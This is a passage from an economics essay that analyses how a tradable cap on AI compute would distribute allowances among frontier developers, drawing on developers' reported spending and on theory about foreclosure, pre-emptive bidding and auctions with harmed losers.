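The leader's share is nearly the same at the two realistic values of k. It falls to 54 percent if k is 1, but that k is far above any in the survey. A low k favours the leader because the value of extra compute falls slowly as a developer gets more. When k is close to zero, doubling a developer's compute roughly halves the value of one more unit, so the leader values another unit more than the smallest developer does until it has about nine times as much compute. When k is 1, doubling compute cuts that value to a quarter, so the two value another unit equally once the leader has 3.2 times as much.

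The weights matter far more. If they were 1.2, 1 and 0.9 instead of 10, 3 and 1, trade would leave the developers with about 35, 29 and 26 units, still close to an even split. If the smallest developer had the highest weight, compute would move to it instead. So the model shows that trade concentrates compute if one developer values it much more than the others do, but it gives no reason to expect that one will.

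It also fits some uses of compute better than others. The measurements cover training, whereas Bornstein and Bedi's cap applies to inference, and answering twice as many questions doesn't make a model more accurate. How much a developer valued serving more customers would depend on how many were waiting and what they would pay.

### Tightening the cap

A regulator who saw the leader buying up allowances might respond by issuing fewer. In this model, that reduces every developer's compute by the same proportion. If the cap falls from 90 units to 45, the developers end up with 31.5, 10 and 3.5 units, so the leader still has 70 percent of the total. The price slightly more than doubles, to 0.0134.

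With trade allowed, the regulator could hold the leader to 30 units, its share of an untradable cap of 90, only by cutting the cap to about 43. The middle developer would then have 9.5 units and the smallest 3.3, instead of the 30 that each could have had without trade. This would suit a regulator that wanted less frontier compute in total, but one that wanted several developers to keep pace with one another would do better to ban trade.

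With equal running costs, the developers would have these same shares without a cap, because their compute is proportional to v^(1/(k+1)) at any allowance price, including zero. Trade therefore removes the levelling effect of the even split, but it doesn't make the leader more dominant than it would be in an unregulated market. With trade, the cap reduces every developer's compute by the same proportion.

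### When small amounts of compute are useless

In Bornstein and Bedi's model, no company ever sells its last unit, because a company with no compute would have an infinite loss. But a real company can close or give up on building its own models, and it may have to if its share of the cap is too small. Bornstein and Bedi say that a state-of-the-art model takes close to 10²⁷ operations to train. A developer with allowances for only a tenth of that must get more, settle for a weaker model or sell, unless it can save up allowances for several years.

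Suppose that in the three-developer example a useful model takes at least 30 units, and a developer without a model has a loss of 1 times its weight. The smallest developer has exactly 30 units. Using them would reduce its loss from 1 to 0.84, a gain of 0.16. The leader would pay about 0.0068 per unit, or 0.20 for all 30, so the smallest developer sells everything and stops building models.

If the middle developer sold about ten units, as it did before, it would have too few left to train a model. Its model is worth 0.47 to it and its allowances would sell for only 0.20, so it keeps all 30. The leader ends up with 60 units, slightly fewer than the 63 it had without a minimum scale, but it has one competitor instead of two. A regulator who watched only the leader's share would miss the loss of a competitor.

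A minimum scale can also make the final distribution of compute depend on the starting allotment again. Hahn and Stavins note a finding by Juan-Pablo Montero that when firms choose among a few distinct technologies, even a constant cost per trade may be enough to break the independence property. A small developer that starts with just enough compute might then keep operating because selling is too much trouble, while one that starts with slightly less would sell its whole allowance.

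If training a useful model takes a minimum amount of compute, a tighter cap no longer shrinks every developer in proportion. Suppose the regulator issues 60 allowances instead of 90 and gives each of the three developers 20. None of them could train a useful model without trade, which may be what the regulator intended. If they can trade, the smallest developer sells ten allowances to each of the others, and both reach 30.

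## Why frontier developers might pay the most for extra compute

The three developers in the previous example had weights of 10, 3 and 1 only because the example needed a leader that valued compute highly. A real developer's bid depends on what it can earn with more compute, what it pays for the chips, and how much money it can raise. (It may also bid to keep compute from a rival, but leave that aside for now.)

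A company that spends a lot on compute wouldn't necessarily bid high for an allowance. Without a cap, each user rents chips until one more hour is worth only what it costs. If Anthropic and a web shop pay the same price, the last hour is worth about the same to both, even if Anthropic rents a thousand times as many hours. Spending figures are only indirect evidence of what a company would bid, though they show whose demand is growing.

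### What developers spend and what chips cost

OpenAI spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025, while Anthropic spent $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion, according to press reports collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Their spending has grown much faster since. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion in 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a planned share sale, lists compute and infrastructure costs of $8.945 billion for the first half of the year, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion more in the third quarter, bringing its nine-month total to almost $19 billion.

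The other three large developers belong to companies that own most of their chips, so they have no comparable bill. Their chips' estimated rental cost is a rough substitute. Epoch AI estimates that long rental contracts in August 2025 cost about $1.30 to $1.60 per hour for the equivalent of one H100. The table applies those prices to Epoch AI's median estimates of each developer's compute at the end of 2025.

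| Developer | Compute spending or rental value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $16.3 billion in 2025, about $50 billion planned for 2026 | Press reports, testimony |
| Anthropic | $6.8 billion in 2025, $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026 | Press reports, company filing |
| Google DeepMind | $18–22 billion a year | Rental value, end of 2025 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | $11–14 billion a year | Rental value, end of 2025 |
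| SpaceXAI | $7–9 billion a year | Rental value, end of 2025 |

Google pays less than this. It designs its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud company's margin, so DeepMind's cost is probably under $1 an hour. Lower chip costs let it bid more for allowances, because a company can pay up to the value of the compute minus the cost of the chip. This advantage would shrink if the cap left many chips idle, since their owners would then rent them out for little more than the price of electricity.

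Epoch AI reported in May that chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent in 2026, and named Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. By mid-October, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

The rise in prices is some of the best evidence that these two developers would outbid others. Together they used perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and their compute was growing faster than the world total. A buyer whose share grows while prices rise must value compute more and more relative to other buyers. Epoch AI calculates that if the pair started at 20 percent and kept growing a third faster than the total, they would have about 80 percent within five years. This is an illustration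 for a market without a cap, not a forecast.

The evidence is weaker for frontier developers as a group. SpaceXAI, for example, might well sell allowances, since its parent company already rents computing capacity to Anthropic and Google.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of it at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the compute they used. If the law required a chip's owner to hold the allowance for it, cloud companies would appear to be the main buyers of allowances, even where a developer rented the chips and paid for the allowances through its rent.

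### Revenue from customers

In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute. By the second quarter of 2026, it was earning $2.08 per dollar, with revenue of $11.6 billion (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). The number of businesses paying it more than $100,000 a year rose from 950 in September 2025 to 11,900.

These are averages over all of the company's compute, including what it used for research. The return on serving customers was higher still. Less than a third of the bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving them, according to Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That is under $3 billion, against $16.3 billion in revenue, so each dollar of compute used for customers brought in more than $5. (Some of that revenue went to the cloud companies that resell Anthropic's models.)

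An extra dollar of compute may bring in much less revenue than the dollars already spent. If every customer who wants an answer at the current price already gets one promptly, more chips add no revenue until demand grows. But an extra chip may earn about as much as the last one if customers are waiting.

Anthropic's recent purchases suggest that customers were waiting. *Anthropic, Amended*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), describes short-term compute that Anthropic buys when demand exceeds its long-term contracts. It costs more than compute under those contracts, and Anthropic's bill for it was $5.0 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX were worth up to $15 billion a year in May, and by November the two agreements came to about $3.1 billion a month (some $37 billion a year) at full delivery. Prices for extra capacity at short notice are closer to what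 an allowance market would reveal than the average price of a long contract.

### The value of a more capable model

Compute also helps a developer build a better model, which may attract more customers or let it charge more. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when demand for coding tools and AI agents was growing rapidly. This suggests a modest gain in capability can bring a large gain in revenue, although better products and a bigger sales force may explain some of the growth.

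Anthropic evidently thinks it has a lot to lose by falling behind. It told investors that rivals would beat it unless it achieved AI that improves itself, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). A company that believes this will pay a great deal for research compute, even if the research earns nothing for years.

Growiec and colleagues argue that the best model might take most of the market. A frontier model is expensive to train, but once it exists, its owner can run copies on whatever hardware is available, so a developer that is slightly ahead can serve nearly everyone. They take this argument from earlier work on dominant firms and do not measure the effect in AI.

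A compute cap would weaken the effect, because it limits how much hardware the leader can use. A leader without enough allowances to serve the whole market would have to turn some customers away, and they would go to the second-best model. If allowances are tradable, the leader can buy them from that model's developer and serve those customers itself. So trade could create a winner-takes-most market that the cap would otherwise prevent.

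The present market may not work this way. OpenAI's model ranked second in November, yet the company is tripling its compute budget. Epoch AI also thinks demand may be surging for open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), such as DeepSeek's, which aren't far behind in quality.

### Why better algorithms do not automatically raise the bid

In the power-law model from the three-developer example, the developer with the best algorithms would pay the least for extra compute. It gets more out of each chip, but for the same reason it has already done more of the valuable work, so it has less to gain from another unit.

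Let e be a developer's efficiency, so that x units of compute do the work of e·x. Its loss is now (e·x)^(−k). As before, v is how much it values lower loss, a is the running cost and b is the allowance price. It buys compute until

k·v·e^(−k)·x^(−(k+1)) = a + b

which gives

x = (k·v·e^(−k) / (a + b))^(1/(k+1))

The amount of compute the developer wants is therefore proportional to e^(−k/(k+1)), where e is efficiency. If k is 0.05, doubling efficiency makes the developer want about 3 percent less compute at the same price. If k is 0.15, it wants about 9 percent less.

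After efficiency doubles, the next unit of compute is worth about 97 percent of what it was. Each unit does twice as much work, but the developer is also twice as far along the curve, where a given amount of work is worth a little less than half as much.

Because the effects are so close, a small change to the assumptions can reverse the result. The model assumes that a developer's benefit rises in proportion to the fall in its loss, so each doubling of compute is worth slightly less than the one before. Efficiency would have no effect on the bid if each doubling were worth the same, and would raise the bid if each were worth more than the last.

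In a winner-takes-most market, profit might rise by about 10 percent for every 1 percent fall in loss. If so, with k at 0.05, profit is proportional to (e·x)^0.5, and doubling either compute or efficiency raises it by 41 percent.

| How the benefit grows | Change in the bid for the next unit when efficiency doubles | Change in compute wanted at the same price |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the fall in loss | −3.4% | −3.2% |
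| By the same amount with each doubling of compute | 0 | 0 |
| By 10% for each 1% fall in loss | +41% | +100% |

In the last case, a developer with twice the efficiency wants twice the compute. The effect would be stronger if profit rose by more than 20 percent for each 1 percent fall in loss. Each unit of compute would then be worth more than the one before, and the developer would keep buying until it ran out of money or allowances.

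Anthropic's history fits the steep case better, though not conclusively. At the end of 2025 it had about two-thirds of OpenAI's compute, and by November 2026 it had the top-ranked model, which suggests that it used its compute well. Yet it increased its spending fourfold in a year rather than wanting slightly less compute. But its revenue also grew fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, so customer demand could explain the purchases equally well.

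### What happens when a cap cuts everyone

A steep profit curve makes a developer want a lot of compute, but it doesn't guarantee that the developer will buy allowances under a cap.

Suppose that before the cap, a developer with the steep curve uses 60 units of compute and everyone else uses 40. The others' benefit follows the original power law. The cap allows only 50 units, and each side receives allowances for half of what it used before, so the developer gets 30 and the others get 20.

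Halving the developer's compute makes another unit worth 41 percent more to it, while halving the others' compute roughly doubles what another unit is worth to them. The others therefore buy about six units from the developer, which ends up with 24. The price of a unit of compute, including the allowance, rises by about 58 percent.

The developer sells because the value it gets from each unit of compute changes little as its total compute changes. It therefore buys a great deal when compute is cheap and readily sells some when the price rises. A user with more essential work, such as a hospital system that reads scans, might use little compute at any price but refuse to sell any of it.

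The example assumes that profit depends only on the developer's own compute. If its rivals lose compute too, it may still win the market with a smaller model, and its bid would stay higher. The example also bases allowances on past use. If the developer and ten other users had instead shared the cap equally, each would have started with about 4.5 units, and the developer would have been the buyer.

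### Skilled staff and good data

Skilled researchers could lower or raise a developer's bid. If they find ways to get the same result with less compute, they have the same effect as a better algorithm, which can lower the bid slightly. But researchers also need compute to test their ideas, and a developer with more researchers has more ideas to test.

A simple formula shows the second effect. If a laboratory's research output is proportional to the square root of the product of its staff and compute, a laboratory with four times the staff of another and the same amount of compute gains twice as much output from the next unit of compute.

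OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, about $8 billion of it on compute. Much of the other $11 billion would be wasted if staff had to wait for chips, at least until the company cut its payroll. This gives a well-staffed developer a reason to bid high in the first year or two of a cap. A newcomer would have less reason to do so, because it could hire fewer people from the start.

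Compute can also help a company hire. When Meta was recruiting for its Superintelligence Labs in 2025, Mark Zuckerberg promised "by far the greatest compute per researcher". Bornstein and Bedi note that nearly 70 percent of people who earned AI doctorates in 2023 went into industry, and cite access to compute as one reason. If allowances let a developer recruit people that other laboratories would otherwise have hired, part of what it pays for the allowances is a recruitment cost.

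Good data, like a better algorithm, mostly helps by letting a model learn more from the same compute. Serving customers can produce data. In Larsen and Dean's example of a company's accounts, 2 percent of compute serves customers whose conversations feed back into training. A developer with many users therefore gets a little research value from the compute it bought to serve them.

### Serving customers may be worth more than research

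The main objection to this argument is that the highest bids may come from buyers who wouldn't use the compute to advance the frontier. Anthropic earned more than $5 on average for each dollar it spent on compute to serve customers, so under a cap it would have good reason to cut research before cutting service. Any allowances it bought might then go to answering questions and writing code for paying users, with little effect on how soon the next model arrived.

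Other industries also have profitable uses for compute. Meta's recommendation systems, which choose posts and advertisements, support an advertising business that brings in more than $200 billion a year. Epoch AI's median estimates leave about 830,000 H100-equivalents for these systems, and renting half of that would have cost around $5 billion a year at 2025 contract prices. If losing half of this compute cut advertising revenue by 5 percent, Meta would lose over $10 billion a year. It could therefore pay around $5 billion for the chips and another $5 billion for the allowances and roughly break even. The 5 percent is an assumption, but Meta could easily outbid a frontier laboratory.

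Google and Meta each have to divide the same chips and money between frontier AI and other uses. Epoch AI estimates that each gave about half of its compute to its frontier laboratory in 2025, though the plausible range runs from roughly a third to two-thirds for Google and up to four-fifths for Meta. Google used about half of its AI compute for its cloud business, which rents chips to DeepMind's competitor Anthropic. If frontier research were always the best use of compute, both companies would have moved nearly all of theirs to it.

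This suggests that the two uses were worth about the same at the margin, so the highest bid under a cap could be for either. But Meta shifted towards frontier AI late in 2025. Its laboratory may also have had to wait for new data centres, so an even split in a year of rapid building isn't firm evidence of how the company would divide a fixed supply.

Developers' own accounts show how they divide compute between customers and research. The evidence varies in quality, and the most detailed set of figures is invented.

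| Company and period | Research and training | Serving customers | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | About half | About half | Calculated from reported spending |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | Most | Under a third | Company filing, by cost |
| Larsen and Dean's example | 68% (64% to improve capabilities) | 19%, plus 2% that feeds training | Illustrative |

In the last row, 4 percent of the compute goes to checking for misuse and 7 percent sits idle. Larsen and Dean offer these numbers to show what a disclosure could look like, so the numbers shouldn't count as evidence of what any company does.

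Anthropic's split partly answers the objection. If an extra unit of compute had been worth much more for serving customers than for research, the company could have moved some compute from research to serving. It kept most of its compute in research, so it presumably thought an extra unit was worth at least as much there. This is compatible with the high average return on serving, because the company may already have been meeting most of the demand it could find.

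Cutting total compute would leave the company less for both revenue and research, and it would have to decide again how to divide what remained. It might protect revenue if investors were nervous, or research if it feared losing its lead. The objection is therefore stronger the less money a developer has.

### Switching from customers to research

Even if a developer buys allowances to serve customers, a cap on total compute wouldn't stop it from using them for research later. The regulator would count the same number of chip-hours either way.

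Part of the switch would be easy, because much of modern research consists of running models, and chips that answer customers' questions can do such work with little change. Examples include a company's own coding agents and reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the developer trains it on the results. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on experiments, not on the final training of its models. Smaller experiments don't need one huge cluster, so chips spread over several data centres could probably run many of them.

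Other compute is harder to move. Amazon, Google and Microsoft run Anthropic's models for their own cloud customers, and Anthropic may have no power to take those chips back for research. Epoch AI estimates that they made up roughly 10 percent of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Microsoft's computing for OpenAI's models may have been up to a quarter the size of OpenAI's own fleet. OpenAI has received no share of the revenue from it since April 2026, so Microsoft, not OpenAI, would bid for those allowances. If a cloud company gets the allowances, more people can use a frontier model, but its developer can't use the compute to build the next one.

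Research took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2024 than in 2025. But OpenAI's total compute was growing about fourfold a year, so the company could change research's share just by deciding how to use new chips. The change therefore doesn't show how quickly OpenAI could move existing chips away from paying customers.

The biggest obstacle is the lost revenue. A developer that stopped serving customers would still have to pay for its chips, since many of its contracts are binding. But a rich developer could afford this for a while. Tully says Anthropic holds $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. That equals more than ten quarters of revenue at the rate of spring 2026. If the company thought it was a few months away from a decisive advance, it could turn away some customers and use the freed chips for research.

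The inference objection therefore doesn't fully answer the concern. Allowances used to serve customers may add little risk in an ordinary year, but they also give the developer compute it could move to research when research becomes most valuable. To prevent this, a regulator would have to limit research separately, with the kind of audit Lifland proposes.

### Access to money

A frontier developer can bid well beyond its current income if investors expect large profits later. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. A company funded only by its sales could not have spent this much.

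Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026, and in October Tully reported that its share sale would probably bring in another $100 billion. It has also committed to hundreds of billions of dollars in future purchases, though the total depends on which contracts are included. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives the lowest total, Tully counts $630 billion, and Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion. About 70 percent of Tully's total is non-cancellable.

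Those contracts could make Anthropic bid higher if a cap arrived soon. It would owe rent on its chips whether or not it had allowances to run them, so the rent wouldn't lower its bid. It would bid up to the value of the compute minus the costs it could still avoid. A company that hadn't yet rented chips would also subtract the rent.

Cloud companies have even more money. Their capital spending was $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Bogaart and colleagues project $770 billion for the year. This spending now takes most of their operating profit, but they could probably still outbid a developer that depends on investors. If they did, they might rent the compute to that developer, use it for their own models or serve other customers.

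Still, a rich company has no reason to pay more for an hour of compute than the hour is worth to it, so wealth mainly affects who gets the hour when another buyer values it more but can't pay.

### When a high-value buyer cannot borrow

Suppose a small company has a project that needs 10 million chip-hours and would be worth $40 million when finished. Each hour costs $1.50 for the chip and $1.50 for the allowance, so the project costs $30 million. The company has only $15 million, and no bank will lend it the rest. A frontier developer gets the hours instead, but they are worth only $30 million to it, so $10 million of value is lost.

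In this case a free allotment would change the result. If the government gave the small company the allowances, the company would need only $15 million for the chips, which it has. It could sell the allowances for $15 million, but it would keep them because it would gain $25 million by finishing the project.

Lenders have reasons to be careful with AI companies. The journalist Felix Salmon notes that a company buying compute years ahead may be losing billions of dollars and may not survive to pay the seller. In *The AI Boom Needs a Market for Compute* (2025), he reports on a plan for a public exchange where companies could buy and resell chip time. Most buyers now have to ask each supplier for a quote. An exchange would help small buyers compare prices and let them sell what they no longer needed, which would make compute better security for a loan. It would also make buying easier for the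 largest developers.

Small laboratories and universities already can't afford frontier training. Training a model with 10²⁷ operations would take about 350 million hours of H100 time, with the chips working at 40 percent of their top 8-bit speed. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, one run would cost almost $1 billion, not counting experiments. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that competing with the industry leaders takes tens of billions of dollars in chips, plus billions a year to run them.

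A well-funded university group can still afford smaller experiments. Renting a thousand H100s for a week costs about $460,000, which the group could pay from a large grant. If allowances doubled the hourly price, the same experiment would cost $920,000, and the group might have to drop it even if the results would have been useful to other researchers.

Frontier developers could also run short of money. According to Cape Fear Advisors, about $213.8 billion of Anthropic's planned compute depends on another company's financing, facilities or approvals, or is under a contract that can be terminated. OpenAI spent far more than it earned in 2025, so its bids for allowances would depend on investors continuing to fund it. If they lost confidence, OpenAI might have to sell allowances to a cloud company or a richer rival, even if the compute was worth more to OpenAI than to the buyer.

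## How rivalry changes what developers and states bid and sell

A developer that competes with the other bidders also benefits from buying an allowance because nobody else can then use it. Foreclosure value is the part of a bid that reflects this benefit. *Entry Deterrence in a Duopoly Market* (Dana and Spier, 2007) describes two established companies that bid for a newcomer's output. Each will pay up to the profit it would earn by selling the output plus the loss it would avoid by keeping the output from the other.

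A bidder can therefore offer more for compute than it would gain from using it. A cap makes this more likely because it fixes the number of allowances. Without a cap, when one company buys a lot of chips, its rivals can still order more, though they may have to wait.

### Paying to keep a rival out

In 1982 the economists Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist and a newcomer bidding for a patent that the newcomer needs to enter the market. Their reasoning also applies to a block of allowances. Suppose a leading developer earns 100 while it has the market to itself. If a rival gets the block, the rival will enter and each will earn 40. The rival will therefore bid up to 40. The leader has no use for the block, but it would lose 60 if the rival entered, so it will bid up to 60 and win.

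The result reverses if the two can share the market more profitably. Suppose the leader would earn 60 and the rival 55 after entry, perhaps because their models appeal to different customers. The leader loses only 40 if the rival enters, so it bids up to 40. The rival is willing to bid up to 55, so it outbids the leader and enters the market.

In general, let M be what the leader earns alone, and let L and R be what the leader and the rival earn if they share the market. The leader bids up to M − L and the rival up to R, so the leader wins if

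M > L + R

The leader outbids the rival when one company would earn more alone than the two would earn between them. This is common because competition usually lowers prices. In both examples, one company would earn 100 alone. The two would earn 80 between them in the first example, so the leader outbids the rival, but 115 in the second, so it does not.

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) lists the assumptions behind the result. The highest bidder must be nearly certain to get the patent, the newcomer must have no other way to enter the market, and the incumbent must not already have competitors. The last assumption is false at the AI frontier, where several developers compete. An incumbent with many competitors loses little when one more arrives, and Gilbert cites a finding by John Vickers that when incumbents already compete and an invention lowers costs only slightly, a newcomer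 may outbid them all.

How hard the companies compete also affects what they bid. According to Gilbert, Boone's work shows that the most efficient company will pay the most for a better production process when competition is aggressive, and the least efficient company will when competition is weak. If the same holds for compute, a price war between developers would raise the leader's bid relative to the others'.

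### The replies from Arrow and Reinganum

Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a company in a competitive industry. Suppose the leader earns 100 from its current model, and a new model would earn 120 and make the old one worthless. The leader would gain only 20 by developing it, because the new profit replaces the old, while a company that earns nothing today would gain the full 120. Economists call the leader's weaker incentive the replacement effect.

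Arrow's monopolist faced no threat from anyone else's invention, whereas Gilbert and Newbery's expected a newcomer to get any invention the monopolist didn't buy. In 1983 Jennifer Reinganum studied a race between a monopolist and a newcomer in which spending improves the chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. When the newcomer seems unlikely to succeed soon, the monopolist is in no hurry to invent something that would replace the profits it already earns. Reinganum found that the monopolist spends less than the newcomer if the invention would make the old product obsolete, and in some cases where it wouldn't.

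Gilbert accepts the result but not as a general rule. If the old product remains a close substitute for the new one, it is easy to construct examples in which the leader spends more than twice as much as the rival. Etro, in *Innovation by Leaders*, adds that the replacement effect disappears and the leader invests more than any outsider if anyone may enter the race and the leader can commit to its research spending in advance. Anthropic's non-cancellable compute contracts could be such a commitment.

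Under a cap, the leader's spending can take compute away from the rival, which it doesn't do in Reinganum's race. Suppose a block of allowances gives whoever holds it a 10 percent chance of developing the new model worth 120, and the rival can't get compute anywhere else. The rival bids up to 12. For the leader, using the block gives a 10 percent chance of gaining 20, worth 2, and avoids a 10 percent chance of losing its present 100, worth another 10. So the leader also bids up to 12.

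If the rival could get the same compute elsewhere, the leader would bid only 2. A cap can therefore cancel the replacement effect, although in this example it only raises the leader's bid to match its rival's. To win, the leader needs another advantage, such as an old model that would still compete with the rival's new one and reduce the rival's profit.

### What resale does to pre-emption

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that their result depends on a hidden assumption that nobody can transfer a patent after winning it. If companies can transfer patents, the more efficient inventor wins the race and then bargains with the other company. One company still ends up with the whole market, but it need not be the existing monopolist.

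Tradable allowances meet Salant's condition by definition. In the first example, a rival that got the block could sell it to the leader for any price between 40 and 60, and both would be better off, so the leader doesn't need to buy the block before the rival does. If the rival could earn more from the whole market than the leader does, the rival would buy out the leader instead. Competition law might forbid either deal, but an allowance market with no such rule would tend to produce one seller whenever one seller would earn more than two would together.

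### How much the leader would have to buy

A real allowance market would be more complicated than the sale of a single block. Many holders could sell to the rival, so the leader would have to buy enough of their allowances to leave the rival short of compute.

Suppose the rival needs 30 units to train a competitive model and nobody else wants the units. The leader earns 100 if it has no competitor, and each developer earns 40 if they compete, so keeping the rival out is worth 60 to the leader. If 50 units are for sale, the leader must buy 21 of them to leave the rival with 29, and it can afford up to 60 ÷ 21, or about 2.9 per unit. The rival can afford only 40 ÷ 30, or about 1.3, so the leader outbids it. If 100 units are for sale, the leader must buy 71 and can afford only about 0.8 per unit, so the rival gets its 30. The two can afford the same price when 74 units are for sale.

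Foreclosure is therefore most likely when the rival needs a large share of the compute for sale. Users outside the five large frontier developers have much of the world's AI compute. If many of them were willing to sell, keeping a well-funded rival from buying would be very expensive, and under an annual cap the leader would have to do it again every year.

### Hoarding among equals

Even identical companies may end up with unequal amounts of a scarce input. Eső, Nocke and White (2007), in *Competition for Scarce Resources*, model companies that first acquire capacity and then compete for customers. Capacity is divided in the way that maximizes the companies' total profit, as it would be through certain auctions or free bargaining. If capacity is very scarce, each company gets an equal share. If total capacity exceeds a certain amount, one company takes much more than the rest and leaves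 some of its share idle.

In an example with two companies, one unit of compute serves one unit of customers. The price customers pay is 90 minus the total number of units served, and serving q units costs a company q²/2.

| Units under the cap | First company holds | Second company holds | Units used | Price to customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| 42 | 21 | 21 | 42 | 48 |
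| 50 | 35 | 15 | 40 | 50 |

When the cap is 50 units, the first company uses 25 of its 35 units. It keeps the other ten idle so that the second company can't use them to serve more customers and bring the price down. The first company starts holding units back when the cap is just above 42, so raising the cap slightly past that point leaves customers with less service at a higher price.

A tight cap gives the companies less reason to hoard, because when compute is very scarce, each can sell everything it produces at a high price anyway. An even split also serves customers at the lowest cost, since costs rise as a company gets bigger. If costs were constant, an even split would not have this advantage, and one company would take all the compute once there was enough to produce what a monopolist would choose to produce.

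Eső and colleagues give two real examples of this kind of hoarding: De Beers bought up uncut diamonds to keep the price of cut ones high, and British petrol companies bought filling stations and poured concrete into the tanks. Avenel and Christin (2011), in *Equilibrium strategic overbuying*, call it warehousing when a firm buys more of an input than it uses and disposes of the rest.

A regulator should count a leading developer's idle allowances as a reserve. The developer could start using them at any time if it had chips available, and it might use them for research instead of serving customers. A regulator might not mind idle allowances if it only wanted less compute in use.

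The wish to shut out competitors can also be beneficial. In the model in *Competitive foreclosure* (Burguet and Sákovics, 2017), it raises both the price of the input and the total amount suppliers sell, which partly offsets the tendency of powerful sellers to produce too little. A binding compute cap would prevent the increase in quantity and leave only the higher price.

### Auctions in which the losers are harmed

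With two bidders, each knows who will get the compute if it doesn't, but with three or more, each has to guess. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti (1996) modeled this situation in *How (Not) to Sell Nuclear Weapons* after Ukraine inherited 176 intercontinental missiles from the Soviet Union. The United States and Russia had no use for the missiles but badly wanted to keep them from other countries.

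In the model, one seller has one indivisible item. Buyer i would gain πᵢ by owning it, not counting the price. If buyer i gets the item, buyer j suffers a harm of αᵢⱼ, whether or not buyer j took part in the sale. A matrix of these harms shows how much each buyer would lose if any other buyer got the item.

Suppose that the item is a large block of allowances and the buyers are three developers. All amounts are invented, in millions of dollars.

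| Who gets the block | Value to the buyer | Harm to the leader | Harm to the follower | Harm to the newcomer | Total for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 30 | – | 40 | 5 | −15 |
| Follower | 25 | 50 | – | 5 | −30 |
| Newcomer | 20 | 15 | 10 | – | −5 |

The most the leader will pay for the block depends on which rival it expects would win otherwise. It will pay up to 30 + 50 = $80 million if it expects the follower to win, but only up to 30 + 15 = $45 million if it expects the newcomer to win.

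In an ordinary auction, the follower bids up to $65 million (25 + 40) to stop the leader, so the leader wins at about that price. The block itself is worth $30 million to the leader, which leaves it $35 million worse off than if the block had not been for sale. But letting the follower win would have cost it $50 million.

The seller can earn even more by keeping the block. It asks each developer for a payment and warns that, if a developer refuses, it will give the block to the competitor that developer fears most. The leader will pay up to $50 million to avoid this, the follower $40 million and the newcomer $5 million, so the seller collects $95 million without selling the block. Jehiel and colleagues prove that no procedure earns more, apart from rounding, when everyone knows the values and harms. Keeping the item is best for the seller whenever each possible buyer would harm the others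 more than it would gain.

Ukraine's experience looked similar. It began dismantling its weapons and received large payments from both the United States and Russia. American aid in 1994 included $350 million for the economy, $350 million for dismantling and a further $200 million from President Clinton. Russia was thought to have cancelled about $900 million of debt.

The threat has to be credible, which means the seller must give the block to the feared competitor after a refusal, even if it would rather make a new offer. A regulator auctioning compute allowances is unlikely to behave like this, but a private holder might hint to a rich developer that its rival has been asking about the same allowances.

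The model also assumes at first that everyone knows the table. Jehiel and colleagues then consider buyers who privately know what the item is worth to them and how much they would harm the others. In an example with two buyers, each value and each harm is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The seller's best minimum price is 3/4, compared with 1/2 if there were no harms, and each buyer pays at least 1/8 even if it gets nothing. When buyers have this private information, the seller may keep the item when selling it would be better for the group, or sell it when keeping it would be better.

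"Efficient" here means best for the parties in the model. In the table, keeping the block is efficient because any sale would leave the three developers worse off in total. That total leaves out customers, who might gain a lot from a stronger newcomer, and the public, whom a stronger leader might harm.

Resale doesn't reliably lead to the efficient outcome either. Jehiel and Moldovanu (2005), in *Allocative and Informational Externalities in Auctions and Related Mechanisms*, study companies that can resell an item until a deadline. With enough time, the same company ends up with the item whoever owned it first, much as in the independence property, but that outcome may be inefficient. In one example with four companies, the total for the group is 6.5 if the first company uses the item and 6.1 if the second does, yet the second always ends up with it. This can happen because a sale needs the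 consent of only the companies taking part, and they can ignore the harm to the others. If every company could veto every sale, the item would go to the first. Jehiel and Moldovanu suggest assigning the item well at the start and then controlling resale.

### When several rivals want the same sale blocked

Foreclosure is harder when more than one company would benefit from it. Suppose a newcomer would pay $30 million for a block of allowances, and two established developers would each lose $50 million if the newcomer got it. Their combined loss of $100 million would be far more than it costs to outbid the newcomer. But neither developer has any use for the block, and each would prefer that the other buy it.

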